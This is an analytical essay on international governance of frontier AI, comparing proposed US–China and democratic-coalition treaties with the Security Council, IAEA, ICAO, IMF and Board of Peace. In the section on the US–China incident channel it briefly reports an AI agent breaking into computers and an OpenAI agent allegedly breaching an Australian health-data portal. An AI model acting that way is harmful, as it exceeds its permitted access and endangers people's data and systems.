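Scher and colleagues argue for privileging the United States and China because either could wreck the agreement by staying out. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Any agreement therefore needs both, and neither is likely to join a body that could outvote it. They add that a treaty is easier to adapt to a fast-moving technology when fewer governments have to approve the changes.

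Forethought bases its case on feasibility. It argues that the likely alternative to its project is for the United States, or a few American companies, to build AGI without giving any foreign partner a say, so giving everyone else 48% of the votes would be a gain. Forethought also prefers a small coalition to a UN-led project, partly because deadlock in the Security Council could not stop the coalition. It concedes that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population.

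These reasons support some of the privileges much better than others. A country that the treaty cannot do without needs assurance that others will not bind it against its will, which a veto provides. But it does not need the power to bind everyone else, which the draft treaty's amendment rule gives it. That power is not needed for speed either, because the Director-General can already change the technical limits overnight.

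Both plans also apply the test of control inconsistently. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, yet neither plan gives it a special role. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves China out because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their proposed treaty and accept inspections without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

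Forethought thinks the other democracies could bargain for more if they formed a coalition before approaching Washington. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, to keep their citizens from working on American projects, or to sell to China instead. Forethought admits that governments are far from considering such threats now, but thinks this could change if leaders believed AGI was close.

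### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not created an institution. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "the two AI superpowers" would start discussions. He said this was possible because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that the talks would be the same if China had the lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

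On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

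Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system rather than joint rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger for notification. He pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

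Ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's November round separately.

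The Shenzhen understanding goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the detail about military decisions comes from Bessent's interview. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". The Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

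These steps resemble the early stages of a sequence that Scher and colleagues sketch in an appendix. It starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and secure lines of communication, then adds confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments negotiate limits only after that. Neither government has shown much sign of intending to go that far. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or hold back AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States also leads its own grouping, Pax Silica, and China sponsors the World AI Cooperation Organization.

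### The states without a seat

Britain called a UN Security Council meeting on AI in 2023, as did the United States in 2024 and South Korea, then an elected member, in 2025. None of these meetings led to a resolution on the subject. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the Council on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected global governance of AI, as he had the year before.

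The United States opposes a body in which it could expect to have a veto, even though a veto would protect it from any rule it disliked. But a state that uses a veto has to do so in public and take the blame, as Russia has found over Ukraine and the United States over Gaza. The United States avoids that blame if the body doesn't exist.

Two days before the meeting, 22 other leaders, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, had asked for the kind of institution that Kratsios rejected. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) included the presidents of Finland, Kenya and South Africa, the German chancellor, and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore. None of the 22 leads a permanent member of the Security Council, although three of their countries, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, were elected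 members at the time.

The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is non-binding and does not define those levels. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the statement.

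The Call asks for several things that the US–China dialogue and the two proposals would withhold from most countries. It is not a direct protest against the dialogue, because it came out four days before the White House announced the agreement and does not mention privileged seats or vetoes. Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands signed it, although Forethought's plan would make them all founders.

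The clearest objection to a bilateral arrangement is that AI incidents also affect countries other than the two leaders. VOA mentions that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government portal for health data. The new channel would let the United States warn China about such an agent, but it gives Australia no right to a warning. Wider reporting would burden Washington and Beijing little, except where a report revealed a weakness that others could exploit.

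The signatories also want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Under the draft treaty, a country that has little computing power today could build more only under rules that the United States and China control. India has refused to join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for over half a century because that treaty gives a fixed group of states rights that others can never acquire, and it could raise the same objection to the draft treaty.

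Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, because their ban applies to everyone. The United States would give up its lead in AI, while Kenya would give up the chance to build systems it has no means to build. This is a good reply to the complaint that the sacrifices are unequal, but it does not address the complaint that Kenya would have to obey rules it cannot change.

The signatories could get part of what they want without the permanent five. The General Assembly can set up a UN body by a vote in which no state has a veto, as it did in 2025 with its scientific panel on AI. Such a body could publish standards and call meetings, but it would need the American or Chinese government's permission to inspect a data centre in that country.

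## How a club of frontier AI states would differ from the permanent five

An AI body needs the strongest states to join, as the UN did in 1945. But the Security Council's record is a good guide to an AI club only if the two would do similar work for similar members. An AI club would have a different task, and its members' lead might not last as long as the permanent five's. Outsiders would also control things the members need, and companies would own most of the technology.

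### Restraining the members themselves

The Council's founders were thinking of threats from another Germany or Japan, so they could accept a Council that was unable to act against the five. An AI body would have to monitor its own leading members, because their developers train the most capable models and exempting them would leave out most of what the body was supposed to control.

Suppose an AI body can order a developer to stop a training run if testers find that the model could help design a pathogen, and only American and Chinese companies train models that capable. If each government can veto orders against its own companies, the body cannot stop an American company's run in Texas if the United States objects. It could stop a run in a country without a veto, such as Brazil, but no company there is training such a model.

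The standard reply is that this objection asks for a body that cannot exist, because no rule binds a great power without its consent. A good deal of history supports this reply. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Under his plan, no state could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and vetoed the plan in the Council two years later. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one explanation, that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to secure lasting American dominance. Ryan (2026) notes in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiation.

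A great power must consent to join a club of states, but that does not mean it must consent again to every decision. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, and neither could veto an inspection that the treaty allowed. From 1995, a World Trade Organization ruling against the United States took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The United States lost many cases and often complied, as when President George W. Bush lifted his steel tariffs in 2003.

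Neither arrangement lasted. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Trade appeals stopped working the same year because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A great power can bind itself in advance, but only as long as it prefers staying to leaving. Even so, both arrangements restrained great powers more than the Council has ever restrained one of its permanent five.

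States also need a reason to consent. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt there will be an AI agreement until the major powers see a similar benefit in restraint.

Restraint might be easier with AI, because a government may want to restrain its own developers to protect its own citizens. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a powerful model that independent testers find too dangerous. Under such a law, the home government would restrain the developers, and an international body would only have to check that it had done so. The rest of Amodei's plan is a coalition of democracies. Ryan objects that inspectors need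 to see the places where the risks are, and some of those places are in countries the coalition would exclude. He is right about that, and it is an argument for including China even in a very small club.

### Whether today's leaders would still lead in ten years

The five kept their seats through large shifts of power because the Charter lists them by name. A list of frontier AI states might go out of date faster. In March 2016 the most celebrated AI system in the world was AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go champion. Google owned its developer, DeepMind, but the developers worked in London, so anyone listing frontier AI states that year would probably have included the United Kingdom and might have hesitated over China. Ten years later, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Business Standard, count the United Kingdom among the countries with no powerful frontier model of their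 own.

The cost of computing power is the best reason to expect a more stable list from now on. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, based on a sample covering perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the total. The supply chain is also narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The same paper, written in 2024, projected that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and need as much electricity as a city of a million people. Very few newcomers could afford a training run of that size.

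A second trend works against the leaders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2026 would cost $100 million in 2028 and $10,000 in 2036. The trend may not hold for ten years, but even at half the speed, tenfold every four years, the 2036 price would be about $3 million, which a university could afford.

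Other countries may not need to train anything, because they can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. An earlier estimate, by a different method, had put the lag at about a year. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a short lag is better evidence of how quickly other countries can use a capability than of whether they could build it. For example, the Saudi company Humain launched a platform in September 2026 that runs on a Chinese open model.

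The United States could therefore still train the best models in 2036 while dozens of countries had models as good as the best of 2026. That would be a serious problem for a club meant to control dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after better ones appear. The club could lower its limits on computing power as methods improved, but it would then have to police many more and much smaller data centres, most of them outside its members' territory. The members below the top may also change. Business Standard reports that the latest model from the French company Mistral beats some advanced Chinese ones.

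### What outsiders can withhold

At San Francisco, the smaller states' main leverage was that they could refuse as a group to ratify the Charter. Some of the states outside an AI club would have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other equipment and materials, South Korea dominates advanced memory and Australia has critical minerals, according to an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity. The European Union's AI law applies to models sold in the EU even if they were trained elsewhere, so its market gives it some leverage over foreign developers.

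Much of this leverage is weaker than it looks. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the American government a say in who may buy them. Australia can mine minerals, but The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. The leverage from minerals therefore belongs mostly to China, a likely member of the club. Most UN members make no chips and refine no minerals.

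Outsiders can also choose between groupings, which they could not do in 1945. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on suppliers that might exploit their position. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). They also agreed to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with cooperation along the supply chain, according to the State Department statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later (News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)).

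China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders, and The Standard reported 37 members by November. At a conference in Shanghai the day after the signing, the UN Secretary-General said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

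Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and the Chinese organization three weeks later. The State Department has since warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in competing initiatives. Governments are still hedging. Days after signing the November declaration, Australia agreed to hold an AI safety dialogue with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such states "swing countries" and thinks they gain influence because Beijing needs partners to build a rival coalition.

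That influence depends on the rivalry continuing. If the United States and China formed a club of two, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty, Kazakhstan could no longer benefit from competition between them. A coalition like Forethought's, which leaves China out, would keep both countries competing for Kazakhstan's favour. So a club that included all the leading powers would be better at controlling dangerous AI but would leave outsiders with less leverage. Even now, outsiders are bargaining mostly for chips, investment and access to models. Neither grouping has given Kazakhstan a say in what American or Chinese companies may train.

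### Companies own the technology

In 1945 the five governments commanded their own armies, so each could carry out a promise to send soldiers. AI is mostly privately owned. Epoch estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that governing frontier AI means governing the five to ten largest companies. To keep its commitments, a government that joined an AI club would therefore also need a domestic law that bound its companies, and officials who could tell whether they complied.

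Companies also spread their operations over several countries. Kazakhstan has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip designer Nvidia, to build what it calls a data centre valley. If an American company trained a model there, the United States would hold the privileged seat, but inspectors would need Kazakhstan's permission to enter the data centre. The American government is trying to keep some control over such places. In November 2026 it moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, according to The Standard.

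Private ownership of AI is a weaker objection to comparing it with nuclear weapons than it seems, though Hatz notes that the objection is common. Governments can take over a technology if they think it is dangerous enough. In 1946, for example, the US Congress gave a federal commission a monopoly over the material for atomic bombs. Governments can also leave an industry private and regulate it, as they do with airlines.

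Private ownership gives other states some power over frontier AI that they lack over a permanent member's army. Germany, for example, can fine an American AI company or ban it from the German market. The company may then change its product everywhere, because running two versions costs more, or it may leave Germany.

### Other ways to give out seats

The membership of a privileged group can change. Ho and colleagues suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as models for a body that would set AI standards and possibly check compliance. Both reserve places for leading states but can change which states hold them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) allocates votes by economic weight, and President Trump's Board of Peace offers permanent membership for money.

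| Body | Who is privileged | How a state gains the privilege | How a state loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Five named states, each with a veto | Charter amendment | Charter amendment that it must ratify itself |
| IAEA Board, 35 seats | The ten members most advanced in atomic technology, and the most advanced member in any region without one of the ten | The outgoing Board designates it for a year | The Board designates another state |
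| ICAO Council, 36 seats | States of chief importance in air transport, in one of three groups of seats | The Assembly elects it for three years | It loses an election |
| IMF | Members with large quotas, which determine most of their votes | Members with 85% of the votes approve a larger quota | Other quotas grow faster; nobody can cut its own without its consent |
| Board of Peace | States that pay over $1 billion in the first year | The chairman invites it, and it pays | The chairman removes it, unless two-thirds of members object |

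#### Designation and election

The IAEA's Statute sets no measure for which states are "most advanced", so the Board has to judge. When China joined in 1984, the Board gave it a designated seat, and the members later raised the number of seats for the most advanced states from nine to ten so that no state had to give up its own. India, which has sought a permanent seat on the Security Council for decades, has had a designated seat at the IAEA from the beginning.

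The Board can also remove a state for reasons other than technology. In 1977 it designated Egypt in place of South Africa as the most advanced state in Africa, although South Africa was well ahead in nuclear technology. Most governments objected to apartheid, and some suspected that South Africa was building a bomb. A membership rule based on capability can therefore be used to exclude a state for its conduct, and the United States and China would consider this before agreeing to such a rule.

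Leading members of the IAEA get a seat and a vote on its Board, but no veto. In March 2022 the Board deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine, including its seizure of nuclear sites, even though Russia and China voted against the resolution. But the Board cannot impose sanctions. It can report a state to the Security Council, where the permanent five have vetoes. Those five are also the nuclear powers recognized by the non-proliferation treaty, under which they accept inspections only at sites they have volunteered. The IAEA is a better model than the Council for choosing leading members, but it has never been responsible for restraining them.

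Even the largest aviation powers stand for election every three years to the council of ICAO, which sets standards for international flights. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine and seized hundreds of leased foreign aircraft. It received 80 votes, six too few, and lost again in 2025. The United States accepts the same risk, partly because it is very likely to win and partly because losing would do it little harm. A state that cannot follow an ICAO standard can usually notify the organization that its own rules differ. The United States would risk much more by standing for election to an AI body with the power to stop training runs.

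#### Quotas

IMF quotas are supposed to follow economic weight. A formula based mainly on national income guides them, and members review them at least every five years. The American share of votes has fallen from about a third at the start to about 16.5%. The most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can still block them alone.

The United States would lose its veto at the IMF if the other members' votes grew by about 12% while its own stayed the same. The total would then rise from 100 to 110, and the 16.5 American votes would be 15% of it. But a change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it. The members have also moved the threshold before, raising it for amendments to the IMF's rules from 80% to 85% in 1978, when the American share was drifting down towards 20%.

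Rising powers can gain voting share in the IMF. A reform agreed in 2010 made China the third-largest member, although it took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it. An AI body could assign votes in a similar way, by computing power or spending. The IMF's experience suggests that shares would shift slowly and that the largest member would keep defending its veto.

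#### A permanent seat for a billion dollars

The Security Council welcomed the Board of Peace in November 2025, in the resolution that authorized a force for Gaza. The charter sent to invited governments, published in Magid's *Full text*, limits members to three years unless the chairman renews them. It exempts any state that pays more than $1 billion in cash within a year of the charter's entry into force. An American official confirmed the offer, according to i24NEWS's *Trump administration proposes $1 billion fee for permanent Board of Peace membership*, but the White House called reports of a fee misleading. States can join without paying, but the three-year limit then applies. The Board of Peace lists its members without marking any as permanent.

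A permanent seat on the Board of Peace, which costs a billion dollars, gives a state little permanence. Trump is chairman by name, with no fixed term, and can remove any member unless two-thirds of the members object. JURIST's *A Veto You Can’t See* (2026) counted 28 members in July, so 19 would have to object to block a removal. The Board also dissolves at the end of 2027 unless Trump renews it by 21 November that year. A state that paid nothing has a term until early 2029 on the same condition, so paying the billion dollars gains a state no extra time before 2029, and none after that if Trump closes the Board. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration would turn the Board into a non-governmental organization, which makes it even less clear what a state's permanent seat would be.

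#### The cost of rewarding capability

Any rule that gives seats to the most advanced states also gives other states a reason to catch up. The non-proliferation treaty avoided creating that incentive by recognizing as nuclear powers only states that had tested a device before 1 January 1967, but this closed list keeps India outside the treaty.

An AI body that designated its leading members every year would have the opposite problem, because France or India could win a seat by training a larger model. How strong that incentive was would depend on the powers that came with the seat. There is no sign that any country built a nuclear industry to get onto the IAEA Board, where a designated member has one vote like any other member. Governments would have a much stronger reason to seek a seat that let them veto orders against their own companies.
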